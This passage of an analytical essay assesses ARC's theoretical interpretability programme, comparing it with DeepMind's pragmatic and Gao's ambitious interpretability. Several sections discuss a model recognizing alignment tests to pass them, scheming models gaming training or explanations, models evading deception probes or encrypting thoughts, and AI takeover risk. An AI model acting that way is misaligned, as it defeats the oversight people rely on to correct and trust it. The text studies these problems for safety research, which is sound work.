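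But this accounts for only 5 of the 16 hidden neurons. Most of the others have many strong connections, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could not match them to anything in the hand-built version. It also found no good way to deal with the errors in its approximate descriptions. So ARC can describe part of the mechanism but can't use that description to work out why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 90%. Sampling easily distinguishes these two figures, since 1,000 random lists measure the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC offers the problem as an open challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection.

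Christiano is blunter in the comments on *Returning to ARC*: "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks." He is probably talking about methods that could scale to much larger networks, because ARC does claim to fully understand the 10-parameter network, which people analyzed by hand. ARC describes that analysis as a warm-up and wants an algorithm to do such analysis instead.

One commenter replied to Christiano that their tool already explains the 432-parameter network and calculates its accuracy exactly from the weights. The code is private, and the posted summary doesn't include how much computation the calculation takes. The commenter also reports that the result matches a sampled figure to six decimal places, with no remaining difference. A sampled figure has random error, so perfect agreement may mean that the tool classifies the mistakes found in a sample rather than predicting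 how many there will be.

### Rare outputs of language models

ARC's earlier experiments on trained networks tried to explain less but used more realistic models. In 2024 Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models, with one, two or four layers, would rank a particular word or word fragment as the most likely next output. They chose outputs with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true rates with more than four billion samples. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the chosen output entirely.

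Two methods of estimating how often a model produces a rare output both did better than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which here favored inputs that made the rare output more likely, did best. The other method, modeling activations, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple distribution to the activations inside it, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output.

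This result was discouraging for ARC's programme, because modelling activations is closer to what ARC wants. Importance sampling has to find inputs that come close to causing the failure. That is possible when the failure is an unusual next word in a small model, but probably not when a network's trigger depends on a cryptographic hash. The activation models need no such input, but they assume that the tail of a distribution has the same simple shape as the middle. They also learn that shape from samples, so they are not fully mechanistic.

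ARC then moved from language models to random networks, a simpler setting, and adopted a stricter standard. It asked whether a mechanistic method could beat sampling, rather than which method was best. The rare-event test in the 2026 paper includes a close relative of one of the activation methods from 2024. This method uses samples to estimate the mean and variance of the input to the final neuron, then assumes that the input is normally distributed. Cumulant propagation beat this method, mainly because it also accounts for third-order cumulants. When the researchers estimated those cumulants from samples instead, the results fell between those of the two methods.

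However, the 2026 comparison doesn't include importance sampling, the method that won in 2024. It shows that ARC has improved on simple models of activations, at least in random networks, but not that it has beaten the strongest known competitor. ARC also has no comparable result for a language model, where the weights are trained and the inputs are text.

### Explanations that have to be learned

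The number of parameters is clearly not what makes these problems hard. The best entries in Phase 2 of the contest beat sampling by a factor of hundreds on random networks with 16.8 million parameters. Trained networks, unlike random ones, need a π, and nobody has publicly shown how to match sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to ARC, because the 432-parameter network is also narrow and deep. It has 16 hidden neurons and updates them ten times, and cumulant propagation does badly on random networks of similar proportions. Some of the difficulty may therefore not come from training. The trained two-layer network ARC described in 2025 avoids this problem because its hidden layer is very wide, but ARC did not finish an estimator for it.

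So the successes with random networks are evidence only about G. They support the idea that an algorithm can calculate a network's average behavior from its weights, at least when the network has little structure. They provide almost no evidence about whether an algorithm can find π, because they didn't require one. In the small trained networks that ARC does understand, people found the explanation by studying the finished weights. ARC's central hope is that an algorithm can find the explanation more easily by following training, and none of these results tests that.

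The teacher-student experiment comes closest, since G had to keep estimating a network's loss while gradient descent changed the network. But nothing updated π as the student learned. G was good enough to guide 256 steps of training at width 8, which suggests that estimates without an explanation stay useful for at least a while after the weights stop being random. The experiment doesn't show how long this would last in a larger network, or whether a search could find the missing structure once the estimates needed it.

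## Whether this is a good bet compared with empirical interpretability

No algorithm has yet found an explanation π for a trained network by following its training, so estimates of ARC's chances rest largely on judgment. People who have worked on the plan put its chance of success from about zero to 20%. Even a low chance could justify the work if success would greatly reduce the danger from AI and other methods were likely to fail. The closest alternatives come from empirical interpretability, where researchers experiment on existing models and mostly look for explanations people can use.

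### From a 10% chance to a small cut in risk

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. To reach them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and use those explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot.

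The plan depends on Christiano's two bets. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. If we take these chances to be 90% and 40% and treat them as independent, there is a 36% chance that both bets are right. If the plan's overall chance of success is 10%, ARC then has about a 28% chance of finishing in time when both bets are right.

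Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He doesn't show the calculation, but he says that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that doing the work now makes success significantly more likely than leaving it for later. Suppose success would halve the risk, and 40% of the chance of success depends on ARC working now. With a 10% chance of success, the relative reduction is 10% × 50% × 40% = 2%, and 2% of a 20% risk is 0.4 percentage points. Christiano also counts some smaller benefits, so his own figures may be lower than the 50% and 40% used here.

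This would be a lot for a group as small as ARC, which lists five full-time researchers. Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall greatly. For example, if 50 projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, a 20% risk would fall to about 7%.

But the result depends on the assumed 10% chance of success. With a 0.1% chance, the same calculation reduces the risk from 20% to only 19.996%. The calculation also leaves out possible harm. One commenter on Christiano's post warns that compressed explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks could help people build more efficient systems with the same abilities.

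### How likely other methods are to fail

Christiano presents ARC's plan as a backup. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, by which he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

He worries that many current methods would fail together. Some researchers adjust the training process so that models generalize better, but very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details. Others build monitoring and controls to stop malicious behavior, but these could fail once people can't recognize such behavior even when another AI system points it out. Better tests might detect the problem, but developers would still need a way to fix it.

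Christiano argues against waiting for existing methods to fail before looking for new ones. He expects that slowing AI down at that point would give researchers months or years, not decades. People would be busy with immediate threats, and AI systems might still be poor at conceptual research. He also doubts that the failures would teach researchers much. In his view, a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face to get a reward differs from one that would try to overthrow a government mainly in how smart it is.

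In the comments, Christiano says that one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC is that there is a 70–80% chance existing methods could in principle be enough. A takeover might then happen only because developers applied those methods badly, so improving them, or getting developers to use them properly, may be a better use of a researcher's time.

Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and the chance of takeover is 50% if they do and 10% if they don't. The total risk of takeover is then 12.5% + 7.5% = 20%. A backup plan that helps only after a breakdown can remove at most 12.5 of those 20 percentage points.

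Another commenter thinks Christiano is too optimistic about existing methods. The commenter describes most current alignment work as more reinforcement learning in environments loosely associated with good behavior, and sees little reason to expect this to work for superintelligent systems. If the probability of a breakdown in the example above were 75%, ARC could remove 37.5 points of risk, three times as much as before. So people who are more pessimistic about current methods have more reason to support ARC, if they think its plan can work at all.

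### What might come out of a failed plan

Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of working, while he gave it about 0%. He admitted that this might sound overconfident. But the stakes are so high that even a small probability would have obliged him to keep working there, so he relied on his own assessment of the obstacles instead of raising his estimate by a few percentage points out of humility.

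He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic. One team was laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, and another was building the approach road in New York by working out how to use explanations nobody had yet found. Even so, he saw a decent chance that the work would produce some neat empirical technique. If so, he thought people should judge ARC by the same standards as other interpretability groups and not penalize it for having had a larger plan.

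Hilton makes a stronger claim for partial success. He bases his personal case for the agenda on an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. He expects it to be useful for the same reason a complete account of a network's workings would be, even if its uses turn out not to be low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection.

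This makes the bet less dependent on every later step working, so it is a reason to value ARC's work even if the applications fail. But it doesn't help if nobody can find the explanations. The framework would still have to explain trained networks, which is the hardest step, and Hilton agreed with Matolcsi that even the intermediate goal is daunting.

### Building on a single idea

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC, wrote what Hilton called the best critique he had read of ARC's agenda. He posted it as a comment on Hilton's overview for ARC, which contains a diagram with heuristic explanations at the bottom and alignment at the top. Vaintrob thought ARC's work on independence was useful, but saw no strong evidence that it belonged at the root of such an ambitious diagram.

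Vaintrob compared this to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, simple systems like the Game of Life. Cellular automata can be interesting and even useful to physicists without being the foundation of physics. Likewise, a better theory of when to treat quantities as independent might help interpretability without becoming a universal theory of it. Vaintrob expected trained networks to have special structure, such as hierarchies and approximate symmetries, that researchers would have to discover by studying the networks. He asked, for instance, what independence assumption describes the random-looking texture of cat fur in a network that generates images, and ARC had no answer.

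Hilton replied by separating four claims, from the most general to the most specific:

1. Explanations should be mathematical objects, not stories that people tell about a network. He was comfortable defending this.
2. They should fit a measure of quality along the lines of surprise accounting. He thought this quite promising.
3. They should be built from independence assumptions. This was a reasonable best guess that ARC should be ready to give up.
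4. They should satisfy a specific list of formal properties. He thought this was probably too specific, and that ARC had spent too much time on it.

In support of the first claim, Hilton argued that stories will not be enough for very capable systems, which may use concepts that people have no words for. He added that a simple training algorithm produces all the complexity in a network through small, automatic steps, so a similar process might produce the explanation. He also said that interpretability based on stories had shown very little advantage over simpler methods on practical tasks.

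That last point is open to dispute. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists improvements that came from studying networks' internals. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another kind of language model. Vaintrob objected to judging interpretability by such improvements. He thought Darwin's theory was progress long before anyone used it to breed better crops, and that interpretability research had similarly revealed real things about how networks work.

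The two also disagreed about how much a theory should assume. ARC plans for the worst case, because assumptions based on today's networks might fail for later ones. Vaintrob replied that a theory can make assumptions and still be robust. Many useful assumptions in physics hold across a range of systems, so small changes don't break them, whereas a tiny change during training could break a theory that requires some quantity in the network to be exactly zero. He expected the mathematics of networks near the realistic ones to be much more elegant than mathematics that makes no assumptions.

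In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), Vaintrob withdrew part of his criticism, which was that ARC was forcing together two separate subjects, logic and statistics. After a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he saw why explaining a circuit might require both. For example, a circuit might search a range of numbers for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and output 1 only if it finds one. If the range contains no counterexample, the circuit always outputs 0, and a full explanation has to include the mathematical fact that there is none. Another circuit might almost never output a string of 100 zeros because its output behaves like 100 coin flips, which is a statistical explanation. A network could contain both kinds of circuit.

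He became more optimistic about ARC but still expected cryptography and the limits of formal logic to rule out any fully general version of the idea. He also still thought ARC lacked results exciting enough to show that the field was productive, and he recommended studying particular systems more closely.

ARC has since moved in that direction. Winer's 2026 overview for ARC describes a cycle in which work on concrete estimation problems clarifies the larger plan, which then leads to new problems. This work produced the algorithms that beat sampling on wide random networks, and they are a much better response to the criticism that there are no results. But random networks contain no learned structure, so these algorithms don't resolve the question about cat fur.

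### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

As ARC became more ambitious, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading ones, scaled back its goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed by the progress so far, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviors that now matter, such as long chains of reasoning by a large model acting on its own. It decided to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones.

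Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, called a steering vector, from the activations while the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

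This helped with a real problem on a frontier model and required very little understanding of the model. The 8% figure is imprecise, though. The vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. Changing the activations may also have had side effects that caused some of the bad behavior, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty of such work.

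The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows why it wanted practical tests. These tools express a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The team spent much of 2024 improving them and judged them by how accurately they reproduced the activations with a given number of features, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. Tests on tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would be more reliable on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The simple steering vector also did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

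Matolcsi hoped that ARC's research would produce a useful discovery along the way, and gave sparse autoencoders as an example of one that came out of a larger research programme. The Google DeepMind team still values them for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal, but no longer considers them useful enough to justify the effort the field put into them. A similar by-product would therefore make up for only a little of the loss if ARC's full plan failed.

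Neel Nanda, who leads the team, prefers simple tools. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. He thinks safety will need a combination of methods that each add some confidence.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that scores well only because it catches a model writing "I should lie now", and would miss a model that lies strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such differences between the proxy and the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, objects that this advice doesn't explain how to notice when a proxy has stopped reflecting the real goal without obvious signs.

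ARC has a similar problem. Beating sampling is the kind of objective test the pragmatic researchers ask for, but success on random networks may be weak evidence that anyone can explain a trained one.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to requiring a plan for impact at all, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. This is a good argument for basic research, but it does less to support ARC, which already has a detailed plan for using its theory. The dispute is about whether that plan can work.

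### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, personally defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. He compares methods that only test behavior to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer for a long time, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects real understanding to remain useful when AI systems change, or at least to give developers warning before a method stops working.

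Gao's evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. A 2022 paper explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. The circuit left out a large part of the network. By 2025 Gao and his colleagues could explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also tested their circuits more strictly, by replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over the general training data.

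The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao's team trained models from scratch to be easier to interpret, while the 2022 paper studied an existing one. Gao thinks the team could extend its methods to existing models. He also concedes that every current interpretability technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise.

One reader replied that people can't fully understand AI systems because the systems contain more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes the answer. ARC avoids the first difficulty by giving the explanation to an algorithm, and it accepts a best guess instead of certainty.

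Christiano considers ambitious interpretability quite similar to ARC's programme, especially when researchers want explanations strong enough to train against. He thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to succeed, but acknowledges that he is biased. He also doubts that any current interpretability method can meet ARC's standard on the tiny AlgZoo networks. Neither group has yet explained trained networks completely, so the choice between them depends on which method people expect to improve.

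### Usefulness, scale and signs of failure

The three approaches have different goals, so a result that counts as success for one may count for little with another.

| | Pragmatic interpretability | Ambitious interpretability | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A method helps with a safety problem more than simpler methods do | People understand a circuit, and the circuit reproduces the behavior | An estimator with an explanation does at least as well as sampling |
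| Where it works now | Frontier language models | Small models built to be interpretable, with looser methods for large ones | Wide random networks and a few tiny trained ones |
| When it could help | Already | Perhaps after ten years of work, or sooner with help from AI | Only after ARC solves several open problems |
| What would suggest failure | No improvement over simple methods | Scores on strict tests stop improving | Continued failure to explain small trained networks |

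Pragmatic interpretability has a clear advantage if dangerous systems arrive soon. Google DeepMind particularly values work that is useful within two to five years, because it considers short timelines the most important to influence. Its researchers aim to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that tests what they have learned, so they can abandon a bad idea quickly.

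ARC's methods will help with a frontier model only if they scale by many orders of magnitude. Christiano wants to capture all the structure a model has learned, however large it is, and to spend more compute as models grow rather than settle for rougher explanations. If that works, ARC's progress on tiny networks could carry over to large ones quite suddenly, but otherwise the work may never apply to frontier models.

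Christiano expects that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now pursuing a specific technical bet. The bet would then take much less time and effort than an open-ended programme. But he has not said which result, by which date, would make ARC stop, so if ARC has no method for trained networks after a year, the bet might be wrong or ARC might just need more time.

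Few people in this dispute want everyone to choose the same approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, several times as many as work at ARC. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't want all work on it to stop. Christiano thinks that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment research, with a little effort on the most promising new methods. Where the next researcher should go depends on that person's skills as well as on each approach's odds of success. A mathematician who can improve ARC's estimators may have much less to offer a team that audits frontier models.

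### Whether developers can train against the result

Training a model to pass a safety test can make the test unreliable. Suppose a probe detects deception from a model's activations, and developers train the model until the probe detects none. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way that the probe misses.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks pragmatic methods are limited because training a model on an interpretability signal favors models that evade it. Developers can slow this by using the signal only to choose between training methods, but their choices still favor models that evade it. Deeper understanding might do better, because researchers could find the cause of bad behavior and correct it there. Another commenter adds that a capable system might encrypt its thoughts, leaving a shallow tool with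 nothing to detect.

The main advantage ARC claims is that its estimates are meant to remain accurate under this pressure. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano contrasts two ways of making a model behave well in new situations. Developers can train it to do well on their data, then adjust its design or training in the hope that it generalizes well. Or they can do what ARC is attempting, which is to estimate how the model would behave in situations they cannot stage and train it directly on that estimate. Christiano thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if every competitive way of training AI produced models that try to game their training.

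One reader asked why such a model wouldn't learn to game the explanation instead. Christiano answered that a scheming model can behave exactly like a good model during training, so a score based only on that behavior would be the same for both. A mechanistic score can differ because it depends on the model's reasoning and what that reasoning would lead it to do elsewhere. He added that ARC would test any proposed algorithm against a scheming model that tries to score well.

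This is a good reason to want a mechanistic score, but it doesn't show that one would be hard to fool. A schemer could still gain from any mechanism that the explanation misses. ARC can't test this yet because it has no estimator for realistic trained networks, whereas researchers can already run experiments on the weaknesses of probes. ARC's approach is designed to have an advantage here, but it hasn't yet been shown to have one.

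### Which parts of a computation matter to people

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that even if ARC could explain everything a model computes, this would not show whether the model is aligned with what people want. Alignment is a relation between the model, a person, what the person meant and the situation. An employee who follows a manager's instruction to the letter may be helpful or negligent, depending on the purpose of the instruction, whether the manager was mistaken and how it affects other people. Many of these facts are not in the instruction, and for an AI system they may not be in the weights either. The same computation can be summarized correctly in countless ways, and we couldn't learn from a complete explanation which summary matters for human purposes.

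ARC expects people to choose a specific question and the estimator to answer it with the help of the explanation, π. Christiano illustrated this in the same discussion when another reader asked about chess programs. Someone might be able to use an explanation of such a program to extract the rules of chess, but only by asking a precise question whose answer is the rules. The explanation wouldn't teach a person the rules. Someone who had the rules could then ask how often the program would attempt an illegal move, and the estimator should answer more efficiently than sampling would.

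This is a reasonable answer where people can state the question. The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about limited properties, such as whether a system used forbidden data, concealed information or took an irreversible action without permission. Preventing a takeover may only require answering questions like these. But the answer does not solve the larger problem of deciding what a good outcome is and expressing it precisely enough to estimate.

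In his overview for ARC, Winer sketches how this might work. An AI system would help its users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences. It would defer to their future selves on hard questions they can't yet answer. It would also have to make the world better in the users' eventual judgment without manipulating that judgment. Winer calls this a real technical problem, and ARC has done little work on it.

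Empirical interpretability faces the same objection. Anthropic's researchers chose what to count as misalignment before they measured the 8%, and they could not have learned what to count from the model's activations. But they could read surprising examples and change their informal definition as they went. ARC has to state an exact mathematical question before its estimator can start, so a badly chosen question may do more damage there.

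### Whether AI can speed up the theory

AI systems can now solve open research problems in mathematics, which might seem to favor a theoretical programme. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. Its researchers already use them extensively, and he was hiring an engineer to build better tools and automate the work as fast as possible.

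Some of ARC's problems are well suited to AI systems. A proposed estimator has a numerical score, so an AI system can write one, measure its error and try again. Claude wrote the code for the 504aldo entry in ARC's contest, for example. Winer says that the search for estimators is also extremely easy to divide up. One group could extend the methods to transformers while others work on Turing machines (a simple mathematical model of computers) or systems from physics. He had academics in mind, but AI systems could also take on separate problems.

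Other problems first need a better definition. The matching sampling principle, for example, still lacks a formal definition of "mechanistic". Matolcsi's doubts about what an explanation should include also concern how to state the task. AI systems could propose definitions, but researchers would find those harder to score. Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them.

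The slowest part of the work could therefore limit how soon ARC finishes. Suppose ARC's plan would take 20 years at human speed, and AI made 80% of the work instantaneous. The remaining 20% would still take four years, which would be too late if broadly superhuman AI arrived in three.

Faster AI progress also shortens the time available, and Christiano's 10% already refers to success before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. His estimate presumably includes the help that ARC expects from AI, so we shouldn't raise it again to account for that help. We have more reason to raise Matolcsi's estimate, which dates from early 2025. He thought a formal language for heuristic arguments would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and such achievements have become more likely now that AI can do much of the technical work.

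AI assistance also helps the alternatives. Google DeepMind reports that some interpretability investigations are now systematic enough for AI agents to carry out, and supporters of ambitious interpretability hope to automate much of their work. ARC would gain more than they do if its main obstacle is a shortage of people to design algorithms and prove theorems about them, but less if the obstacle is deciding what to prove. For trained networks, ARC has not yet written down the algorithm whose success it would want to prove.
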